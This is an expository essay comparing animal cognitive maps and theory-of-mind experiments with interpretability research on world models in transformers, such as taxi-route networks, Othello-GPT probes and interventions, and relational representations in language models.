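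The first condition is particularly hard to meet with wild animals, because nobody knows where they have been. Harten, Katz and colleagues, in *The ontogeny of a mammalian cognitive map in the real world* (2020), addressed this by fitting GPS devices to 22 young fruit bats before their first flight outdoors, so they could tell when a bat flew a route for the first time. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, reports that the bats often flew straight between two places along a route they had never used. Many of these flights neither began nor ended at the roost, which makes path integration an unlikely explanation. When the researchers released bats in unfamiliar places, the bats frequently flew straight home.

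The third condition is still a problem. The researchers sent drones up to the bats' altitude, where the city's towers were clearly visible, according to Tel Aviv University's *Bats navigate just like humans* (2020). A tower can help a bat locate itself on a mental map, but a tower near the goal is also a beacon. Miller thinks beacons could explain some of the flights but that the bats clearly have a detailed and flexible representation of their range. A companion study, *Cognitive map based navigation in wild bats* (2020), recorded 3,449 nights of flight by wild bats and used simulations to rule out several strategies that don't need a map.

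An animal can also have a map that doesn't support shortcuts. *Wild cognition* distinguishes Euclidean maps, which represent distances and directions, from topological maps, which represent a network of connected routes. Baboons and capuchin monkeys seem to depend on such networks when they forage. A topological map is enough for finding a detour along known routes, but not for taking a shortcut across open ground. Taxi drivers have to stay on the streets, so a topological map could be enough for them.

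### Transformers that drive taxis

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was a sequence of tokens that gave the starting point, the destination and then every move, such as north or southwest. The training data included no street names, map or English text. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of travel separately.

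The researchers made three sets of routes from the same city: shortest routes, shortest routes computed after randomly changing the length of each street, and random walks. On routes between pairs of places not in the training data, every network's top choice was a legal turn nearly 100 percent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

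Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, though. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are seldom full. A test often has to cover sequences of several moves to tell positions apart.

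### Two routes to one junction

Suppose two taxis are bound for the same address. One drives north and then east, the other drives east and then north, and both arrive at junction J. The same moves are now legal for both, so a network that tracks the junction should allow the same continuations after either route. If it allows "east, east, south" after one route but gives one of those moves a probability below 1 percent after the other, it is treating J as two different places. Vafa and colleagues call this a compression error. A pair of routes scores 1 if the network allows the same continuations for both and 0 otherwise.

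Now suppose the second taxi stops a block short, at junction K. Some continuations are legal from J but not from K, and a network with a good map should allow them from J and reject them from K. Vafa and colleagues call this "distinction" and score it by recall and precision. If ten continuations separate J from K and the network finds two of them, its recall is 0.2. If the network treats six continuations as separating J from K but only two of them do, its precision is 0.33.

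The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's move with a random legal one or with the legal move that the network rated least likely. They always left enough moves to reach the destination.

| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
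| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random detours at 1% of moves | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random detours at 10% of moves | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, random detours at 75% of moves | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Valid routes, least likely move at 75% of moves | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The networks trained on shortest routes failed after very few detours. This may be partly because their training routes included no wasteful turns, so even one detour produced a sequence unlike any in the training data. The lack of wasteful turns could also lower their recall, since a legal continuation may still deserve a low probability if no sensible driver would take it.

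Random walks include all kinds of wasteful turns, and the network trained on them handled detours much better than the one trained on shortest routes. Variety seems to have helped, as it did for the pigeons that learned a general rule from 768 pictures. But there were also far more random walks (91 million, against 2.9 million shortest routes), so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

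Finally, the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They had the network generate routes for 6,400 pairs of places, then used an algorithm that kept to real streets where possible and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether occasional random errors could explain this, they took correct routes and changed moves at random, at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. This control rules out randomly scattered errors as the explanation, but not errors that come in runs because the network no longer tracks its location correctly.

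### Lost on a good map

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the random-walk network's internals and concludes that its main problem was losing track of the taxi's position. For each intersection, the researchers averaged the network's internal activity over many rides to get a characteristic pattern. These patterns let them identify the taxi's current position on new rides with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. Simple probes also predicted, with 89 percent accuracy, which intersection a legal move would lead to, when tested at intersections left out of their training.

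The researchers also tested whether the network uses these patterns. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its position with the pattern for another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network chose the correct move for the new position. It never chose that move without the replacement, and chose it in only 8 percent of cases when the replacement pattern came from a random intersection.

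The network's routes implied a strange map because its patterns for different intersections overlap. It has to fit thousands of them into a few hundred dimensions. When the signal for the current position gets weak, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the network makes a move that would be legal there. These errors happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination, which forced detours produce but which were very rare in training.

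The compression test had a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that met at one junction, and the network's internal activity represented the correct junction for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still almost always represented the shared junction correctly. A low score therefore doesn't show that the network treated one junction as two, because the test also has the auxiliary demand of handling long, unfamiliar rides.

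The researchers also strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout each ride. This raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on rides with detours from 63 to 72 percent. The improvement supports their explanation, but many failures remained, so a weak position signal can't be the only cause.

The original verdict looks right for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could read positions with 90 percent accuracy for only 13 percent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17 percent in the one trained on altered shortest routes. Their probes recovered less than a quarter of the streets in either. Both networks did have what the researchers call a goal compass, a representation of the destination's direction that influences the choice of moves. A compass and some knowledge of which turns are usually legal could get a taxi through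 familiar kinds of routes but would be little help after a detour.

### What the detour test can show

Bennett's conditions apply unevenly to a network trained on taxi routes. The experimenter can easily guarantee novelty by checking the complete training data, much as the bat researchers had every flight. There are no landmarks to see from a new angle, since the destination is only a token. The experimenter can't remove path integration, because the network can locate the taxi only from its starting point and moves. But path integration alone would not be enough to pass, because the network could know how far the taxi has gone without knowing which streets meet at the next junction. The compass is the closest thing to a beacon, and forced detours control for it well because they make the taxi go the wrong way.

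A pass is therefore fairly strong evidence that the network has a topological map. The test can't show whether it has a Euclidean one, because the taxi never leaves the streets, so the test is closer to blocking a road than to the sunburst maze. A failure is much harder to interpret, for the same reason as with Tolman's rats. The network may have no map, or it may have one but fail to track its position in an unfamiliar situation.

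Keeping the test within the range of the training can reduce this ambiguity. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* by choosing starting points and destinations that required no longer planning than the training routes. They also found that networks with more layers did substantially better. Beckmann and colleagues tested a network of this design, which has as many layers as the original random-walk network but uses much shorter vectors. It succeeded on 78 percent of rides with detours, compared with 63 percent for the original. Its internal map was no more accurate, but it lost track of its position less often.

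A flawed map may still count as a map. The London Underground map gets most distances wrong but is still very good for working out where to change trains. Under Vafa and colleagues' formal definition, a network recovers the true map only if it allows every legal sequence of moves and no others. No person would meet that standard. Bennett mentions research on systematic distortions in people's mental maps, and nobody takes those distortions to show that people have no maps.

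If a world model is a representation that preserves some structure and that the system uses, the random-walk network has one. It preserves most of the streets, and the network's moves change when researchers change its position on that map. The shortest-route networks preserve so little that their representations can hardly be called maps of Manhattan. But even the random-walk network gives bad directions on long rides, so Vafa and colleagues were right to warn against relying on it, although its map is less at fault than they thought.

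### Planets without Newton

A map can also be too narrow, working only for the task the network was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts something well has learned a structure it can use for other tasks. Their inductive-bias probe is a behavioural test rather than a small classifier. It gives the network a little data on a new task and examines how the network fills in the rest.

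In a simple example, a counter moves along a line of five squares. Starting from the first square, "right" and "right, right, left" both end on the second. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, train the network further on a few labelled sequences, and repeat this with many different labellings. A network that learns in terms of squares should always give those two sequences the same label, and should often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 on the same-square measure and 0.68 on the different-square measure, although its top choice of move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

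The main experiment used planets. The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. In Newton's law, this force depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted them, and it returned a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search found Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

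That comparison may be unfair to the transformer, which had to work out the masses from the orbits. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass. The planet also pulls its star slightly, but the data recorded positions only to about 0.014 of the Earth–Sun distance, and even Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 of that distance. The data may therefore not have contained the planets' masses. This doesn't easily explain why the predictions failed to follow the inverse square of the distance, which the transformer could have worked out from the positions. The evidence that it had not learned Newtonian mechanics is still good, but a better control would have withheld the masses from the comparison model too.

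Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks group situations by which moves are legal next, rather than by the full state of the world. They found signs of this on the line of squares and in the board game Othello. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the random-walk taxi network, where intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns. But that network also distinguished between those intersections, and the grouping was somewhat useful because when the network confused two similar intersections, its next move was usually still legal. Grouping by legal moves is therefore not evidence that a network lacks a map.

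### Maps in general language models

All these networks learned only from sequences of moves or positions. A general language model has read about Manhattan and about maps that people have already made, but reading about a map is different from making one. When a prompt describes a new place, the model also has to learn the layout in context. The taxi results are therefore weak evidence about whether a chatbot can use a map.

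Ida Momennejad and colleagues made an early attempt to find out with CogEval, published in 2023. They adapted tasks from research on human planning, described connected rooms to eight language models, and asked for routes, including detours and shortcuts. The models handled some simple layouts but also invented connections and went round in loops. An early title of the paper ended with "No emergent planning". *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) cites the paper and proposes dividing planning among several modules. The models tested in CogEval, including GPT-4, and their scores are now far out of date.

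The same goes for the language models that solved puzzles about three people in three seats in Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study. GPT-4 got every fully specified puzzle right but scored only 0.21 for compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often accepted different further clues for each set.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied how models represent such information. They tested 11 models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of relation, including family trees and age comparisons. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer questions about relations the prompt only implied, such as who Carol's grandmother is. They did as well with random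 three-letter strings as with ordinary names, so they were not relying on what they knew about the names.

The researchers then combined internal activity from different prompts in what they call a mosaic experiment. A second prompt said that Daisy has daughter Eve and Eve has daughter Fiona. They replaced the activity at the first mention of Beth with the activity at the first mention of Eve. If a model stores "has mother Daisy" as a fact attached to Eve, it should say that Eve's mother is Daisy. Instead, the models answered that Eve's mother was Alice and her daughter was Carol. Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, so the models must represent the place separately from the name.

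The two parts also add up in a simple way. If φ stands for a pattern of activity, then the activity for a name in a given place is roughly

φ(name) + φ(place)

Subtracting a model's activity for a name in one place from its activity for the same name in another place cancels out the name and leaves only the change of place. When the researchers added this difference to the activity for one person in a new prompt and subtracted it from the activity for another, the models mostly answered as if the two people had swapped places.

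Another mosaic tested whether the models work out each person's position in the whole family as they read, much as an animal using path integration updates its position with every step, or store the separate links and join them only when asked. The researchers used a prompt in which Alice has *mother* Beth and Beth has daughter Carol, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They took the activity for the second relation from this prompt and put it into the original one, where Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The models should then call Carol a sister if the transplant carries her position in the family, and a granddaughter if it carries only the link from Beth to Carol.

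The models mostly answered as the link account predicts, but some answers moved towards the transplanted position, especially with family trees. The models may therefore use both links and positions, and Qin and colleagues do not know why the balance varies.

The researchers also planted what they call false memories by changing a small set of the stored values that attention retrieves. The changed models said that Alice's daughter is Beth but that Beth's mother is Daisy, which can't both be true in a single family tree. This shows that the models retrieve a relation separately in each direction, and that nothing forces the two answers to agree. However, the researchers' changes caused this contradiction, and the models did not make the mistake on their own.

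These models have cognitive maps in Gallistel's sense, and the maps look more like the baboons' network of routes than a floor plan. It is still unknown whether the models could pass a test like Tolman's, because the tasks involved only three people and two links and did not require finding a way through space. Even a correct shortcut would not show what kind of map they use, because a model told every distance and turn could add them up to find the direct route without representing the whole layout. Path integration raises the same problem in animals, but with a language model, researchers can transplant part of the internal activity and see which answer results.

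## Othello-GPT: reading and changing a board inside the network

In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, the computer scientist Kenneth Li tells a story he credits to his colleague Martin Wattenberg. Two friends play the board game Othello beside an open window, speaking only to call out their moves. A crow outside can hear them but can't see the board. After many games it starts calling out moves of its own, and nearly all of them are legal. Li trained a network to do much the same.

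The crow might be relying on statistics about what it has heard, such as which openings are common. Then the friends find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, arranged in a grid that matches the position on their board. After each move, the crow nudges another seed into place. The seeds show that the crow keeps track of the board, but not that it uses them to choose moves. So one friend distracts the crow and rearranges some of the seeds. The crow looks at them again and calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which is good evidence that it does use them.

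A network's activations are hard to read directly, so researchers need a probe to find a board in them. But a powerful probe could work out the board on its own, even if the network doesn't represent one.

### Learning from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc's colour depends on the moves made since it was placed.

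Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network received no information that a board existed or that C4 is next to D4. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of human championship games, made an illegal choice 5 percent of the time.

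To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another network without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent on games it could not have seen. This rules out memorised games as the explanation, but the network could still have relied on statistics about which moves tend to follow which.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to classify that square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong about 20 percent of the time at best. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe was wrong 26 percent of the time. An untrained network also preserves some trace of the moves it receives, so a probe that computed the board from those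 traces should have done well there too.

The researchers concluded that the network represented the board in a complicated, nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a much simpler form by labeling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, a linear probe was right for up to 99.6 percent of squares, compared with about 75 percent when the labels were black and white.

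The reason is that the colour of "my" discs changes every turn. Let s be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is theirs, and let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then the disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

colour = s × p

A linear probe can add s and p but can't multiply them, so a network that stores s in a simple form will seem to store colour in a complicated one. s alone doesn't help to predict the colour. In Li's data about 53 percent of squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 percent of the time. The linear black-and-white probes did roughly that well.

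Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. People see black and white discs, so Li and colleagues looked for black and white. But the rules are the same for each side, and a network that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" can use one set of calculations for both players. If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes, they might well have concluded that the network had no internal board, which would have been under-attribution.

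### Does the network or the probe have the answer?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised another way to check whether a probe does the work itself. They studied a language network called ELMo, using probes that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control, they gave each word an arbitrary label from the same list of 45. "Cat" might always get label 17, for example, and "run" label 3. ELMo could not have learned these labels from English text, so a probe that got them right must have memorised them itself. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

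selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could also learn almost any labelling of the words, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo.

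Pfungst tested whether Clever Hans or his questioner knew the answer by keeping it from the questioner. Hewitt and Liang do the reverse by using arbitrary labels that the network can't have encoded, so any correct answers must come from the probe. Their result is less decisive than Pfungst's, because a high score on these labels shows only that the probe could have memorised the real ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that the control is too unlike the real task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control it always has the same label, so a probe does best by simply memorising each word's label. This matters for Othello because a probe might be bad at memorising arbitrary labels and still be able to calculate which discs have changed colour.

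Controls of this kind work better when they target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes for two general language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly when researchers transplant them. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same point in the reasoning, so these probes could learn only from position. The real probes in the main analysis all outperformed their controls.

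In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) similarly measured how much of an Othello board a program could predict without working out captures. Garg gave simple programs a record of who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago. The programs got about 80 percent of squares right, more than the 74 percent a linear black-and-white probe achieved with Othello-GPT's activations. The black-and-white score is therefore no evidence that the network keeps track of captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" got 99 percent, well above the 81 percent the programs reached on that version of the task. This is strong evidence that the network has worked out the captures, because a linear probe is too simple to do so and the record of placements doesn't contain them.

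### Moving the seeds

To change the board inside the network, Li and colleagues chose one disc and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as the other colour. They repeated this in each later layer, because the network otherwise tended to restore the original colour. They then compared the network's top predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position. Its predictions without the intervention averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same altered boards.

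The researchers adjusted the activations only until the probe's output changed, without steering the network towards any particular move. The new moves therefore tested whether the rest of the network uses the information the probe decodes.

The researchers also tested the intervention on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, such as boards with two separate groups of discs. The network averaged 0.06 errors with the intervention and 2.59 without it. Statistics about complete games can't easily explain this, because no game leads to these positions. The network must have some way of working out legal moves from a board that also works on boards it could never have encountered.

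Nanda and colleagues got equally good results with a much simpler intervention. They changed a disc from "theirs" to "mine" by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations, which gave an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction gave an average of 0.02 errors.

However, the network uses more than the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough as the board fills up, because each empty square is then more likely to be a legal move. Changing the internal board still changed the network's moves late in the game, which suggests that the network combines at least two methods. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats this parallel use of many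 different mechanisms as an important difference between language models and people.

### A bag of heuristics

These experiments don't show how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that it uses many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 were already occupied, the network becomes more likely to represent B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the two beside it. When it is wrong, later layers usually correct the mistake.

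The network also seems to work out the legal moves from the board using local rules. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move on some square legal. For about three-quarters of them, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in the later layers that detected the pattern, or a small group of patterns including it, almost perfectly. Other neurons mainly tracked how far the game had gone. This is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early on, which is one of the surface statistics the crow might have used.

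Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, extended this work by fitting a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to each neuron's activity. In the layer where this worked for the most neurons, the questions explained most of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one board pattern at a time. Outside the centre of the board, this almost eliminated the move that the pattern makes legal in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons clearly help to produce the moves, but the network usually still produced the move without them, so other mechanisms must contribute too.

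Some readers who commented on Lin and colleagues' post questioned whether the network could have worked any other way. The obvious method, replaying the game one move at a time, can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to make many checks at once. One reader added that even an ordinary program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks. Someone who saw only those checks might not realise that they all came from a few lines of code. Lin and colleagues say they can't rule out a compact procedure alongside the rules they found.

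### Is a board made by heuristics a world model?

The board inside Othello-GPT is a world model by the definition used here, because it preserves the arrangement of the real board and the network uses it to predict moves. How it got there doesn't matter much. A map of a town is still a map if a hundred people each measured one street and someone combined their measurements.

Some other definitions of a world model require more. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes human world models as compressed, and thousands of rules about particular squares are not very compressed. A person who understands how captures work could play on a ten-by-ten board straight away, but a rule about A4 and B4 doesn't apply to squares that didn't exist in training. So there is good evidence that Othello-GPT has a model of the current position, but much weaker evidence that it has a general model of the game.

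Changing the rules would help test whether a network computes the board separately from the legal moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of Othello-like games that can differ in the starting board, in which moves are legal and in what happens to the discs after a move. Suppose a network learns two games with the same captures but different legal moves. A network that computes the board separately should be able to use one board representation for both games, but there is no reason to expect this of a network that has only learned which moves tend to follow which.

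In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules of Othello inside the network. They found that linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, capturing nothing and playing out of turn. But a network trained to predict legal moves has to contain information about legality, however it computes it. Cao and colleagues did not intervene on these representations, so their results don't show that the network uses them as rules.

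The training data also make a big difference. Cao and colleagues cite earlier tests by Vafa and colleagues in which the network trained on championship games sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems, much as training on random walks produced a better map of Manhattan than training on shortest routes did. Li's nonlinear probes were wrong about at least 9 percent of squares in the championship network, or about six squares per board, and one wrong disc can make an illegal move look legal.

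### Using a board and learning a new one

In *Does AI Understand the World?*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng calls Othello-GPT "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models". Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that the network has an internal board and uses it, but asks what this shows about its ability to build another.

Wu imagines two systems with the same map of a town with six places and the same method for finding routes. Both can answer every question about the map, including new ones. Each is then told all the connections between places in a different town. One system draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one, a difference that no test on the first town could have revealed.

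Othello-GPT got its internal board from a training algorithm that adjusted its parameters over millions of games. Without that algorithm, the finished network may be unable to learn any other game. The comparison with the crow makes this easy to overlook, because we naturally assume that a crow that learned Othello by listening could learn another game the same way. Vafa and colleagues found a related limit even when training continued. When they trained Othello networks further on small new tasks, the networks did not generalise in a way that reflected the board.

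### Other networks and general language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board. Li's result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network design. But the models were trained specifically on Othello, so the study doesn't show what a chatbot learns about the world from ordinary text.

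Some networks seem to represent more than the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, internally represents good future moves, and that in some positions these representations are crucial to its choice of move. Leela receives the board as input and was trained to win, so its training favored looking ahead much more than Othello-GPT's did.

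For general language models, much of the evidence comes from probes alone. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the locations of named places from the activations of Llama-2 models. Garg checked how much of this result the spelling of the names could explain. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in location that a method predicts.

| Places | Spelling alone | Smaller Llama-2 | Larger Llama-2 |
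|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The spelling of a place name is surprisingly useful for predicting its location, partly because names can include a state or borough. For the world and the United States, probes of the models still do much better than spelling alone. For New York they do no better, so their scores are not evidence that the models have a map of the city. The models may lack one, or the probes may be designed to detect the wrong form of map, as the black-and-white probes were for the board in Othello-GPT.

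### Place cells

Neuroscientists studying cognitive maps in animals have faced the same problem of telling correlation from use. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Researchers can work out where the rat is by recording from enough of these place cells. This is much like using a probe and has the same limitation, because the cells could reflect the rat's location while some other part of the brain chooses its path.

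One way to test whether place cells guide a rat is to remove them. In 1982 Richard Morris and colleagues, including O'Keefe, found that rats with a damaged hippocampus had great difficulty finding a platform hidden just below the surface of cloudy water. The rats could still swim to a platform they could see, so the damage had not made them unable to swim or unwilling to escape. But the damage destroyed far more than place cells, so the experiment could not show that those cells in particular guide the rat.

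A 2020 experiment by Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues came much closer to moving the crow's seeds. Mice ran along a virtual corridor and learned to lick for a reward at a certain spot. The researchers identified the place cells active at that spot and used light to activate a few of them when the mouse was elsewhere. The mice then tended to lick in the wrong place, which is good evidence that place cells help guide behaviour.

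Reading and changing an internal representation is far easier in a network than in an animal. Researchers can record every activation, replay the same game with a single change, and compare the network with an untrained copy. In an animal, they can record only a small fraction of the neurons, and no two trials are quite the same, so they have to rely more on behavioural controls.

Intervening on a network or a brain can produce a state that would never occur naturally, so the response may show what the system can do with that state rather than what it normally does. Li's impossible boards are strong evidence against memorised games partly because no legal game could reach them, but for the same reason they are weaker evidence about how the network plays an ordinary game. The interventions also worked on ordinary positions, which reduces this concern.

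Researchers with full access to a network also need to know what to look for. In Othello, the contents of the 64 squares and whose turn it is determine every legal move, and researchers can check their probes against the true board. As Li points out in The Gradient, people know at most a small part of the world model that a general language model would need. If a probe of such a model finds nothing, the model may lack the representation being tested, or it may divide up the world in a way that nobody has thought to test.

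## Chimpanzees, false beliefs and models of other minds

To predict what will happen around people, a subject has to predict what they will do, and people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are false. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the standard test of whether a subject understands this, the Sally–Anne task. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Children then have to say where Sally will think the marble is.

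Tracking the key was enough in the story about Anna's key, but tracking the marble gives the wrong answer here, because the marble is in the box and Sally will look in the basket. The right answer requires a second record, of where Sally last saw the marble, and this record must not change when Anne moves the marble. A world model that covers other agents therefore has to include something about what they see and believe. Psychologists call the ability to attribute such mental states a theory of mind. Children usually pass tests like this one only after age four.

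### From begging to competing

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and gave her photographs, one of which showed a solution. Sarah usually picked the solution, and Premack and Woodruff concluded that she had recognised what the person was trying to do. But she might just have picked an object she associated with the scene, as one associates a key with a lock.

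In *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing*, Povinelli and Eddy (1996) let chimpanzees beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. In one pairing, one person had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket beside hers. The chimpanzees begged from a person who faced them rather than one who had turned her back, but in most other pairings they were equally likely to beg from either person. They seemed not to understand seeing at all.

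Changing the experimental setting reversed that conclusion. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, note that almost all the negative results came from experiments in which a chimpanzee had to cooperate with a human. Reports from the wild that suggested some grasp of other minds mostly involved chimpanzees competing with one another. Chimpanzees rarely get help finding food that one animal could keep for itself, so an experiment that relies on a helpful stranger is an odd way to test what they understand about other minds.

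In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues therefore had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. (Conspecifics are members of the same species.) The dominant took nearly everything it could see and reach, but the subordinate often got food that only the subordinate could see. It could have done this by watching which way the dominant went and taking the other piece. So in some trials Hare and colleagues gave the subordinate a small head start, which forced it to choose before the dominant came in. It still tended to go for the piece the dominant couldn't see.

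Subordinates might also have preferred hidden food because they feel safer eating beside a barrier. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found the preference again, but only in some testing spaces, and suggested that the layout changes how intense the competition is. Another explanation, the "evil eye" hypothesis, is that subordinates avoid any food a dominant has looked at. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes how Kaminski and colleagues tested this with a game in which two chimpanzees took turns to choose from three buckets. Both had watched someone put food in one bucket, but only the subject had seen food go into another. When the competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight, the subject avoided the bucket they both knew about, because that food was probably gone. When the subject chose first,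 it had no reason to avoid either bucket.

By 2008, there was good evidence that chimpanzees take account of what others have and haven't seen. But apes had failed several false-belief tests in which they had to choose food based on what a competitor wrongly believed.

### Watching where apes look

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues recorded apes' eye movements instead of having them make a choice. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched a short film in which someone in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man sees where King Kong hides and goes to fetch a stick. While he is away, King Kong runs off. The man comes back and walks towards a point midway between the haystacks, and the researchers measured which haystack the ape looked at first. A second film used a stolen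 stone and two boxes.

| Film | Apes tested | Looked first where the man had last seen the target | Looked first at the other place | Looked at neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Boxes | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |

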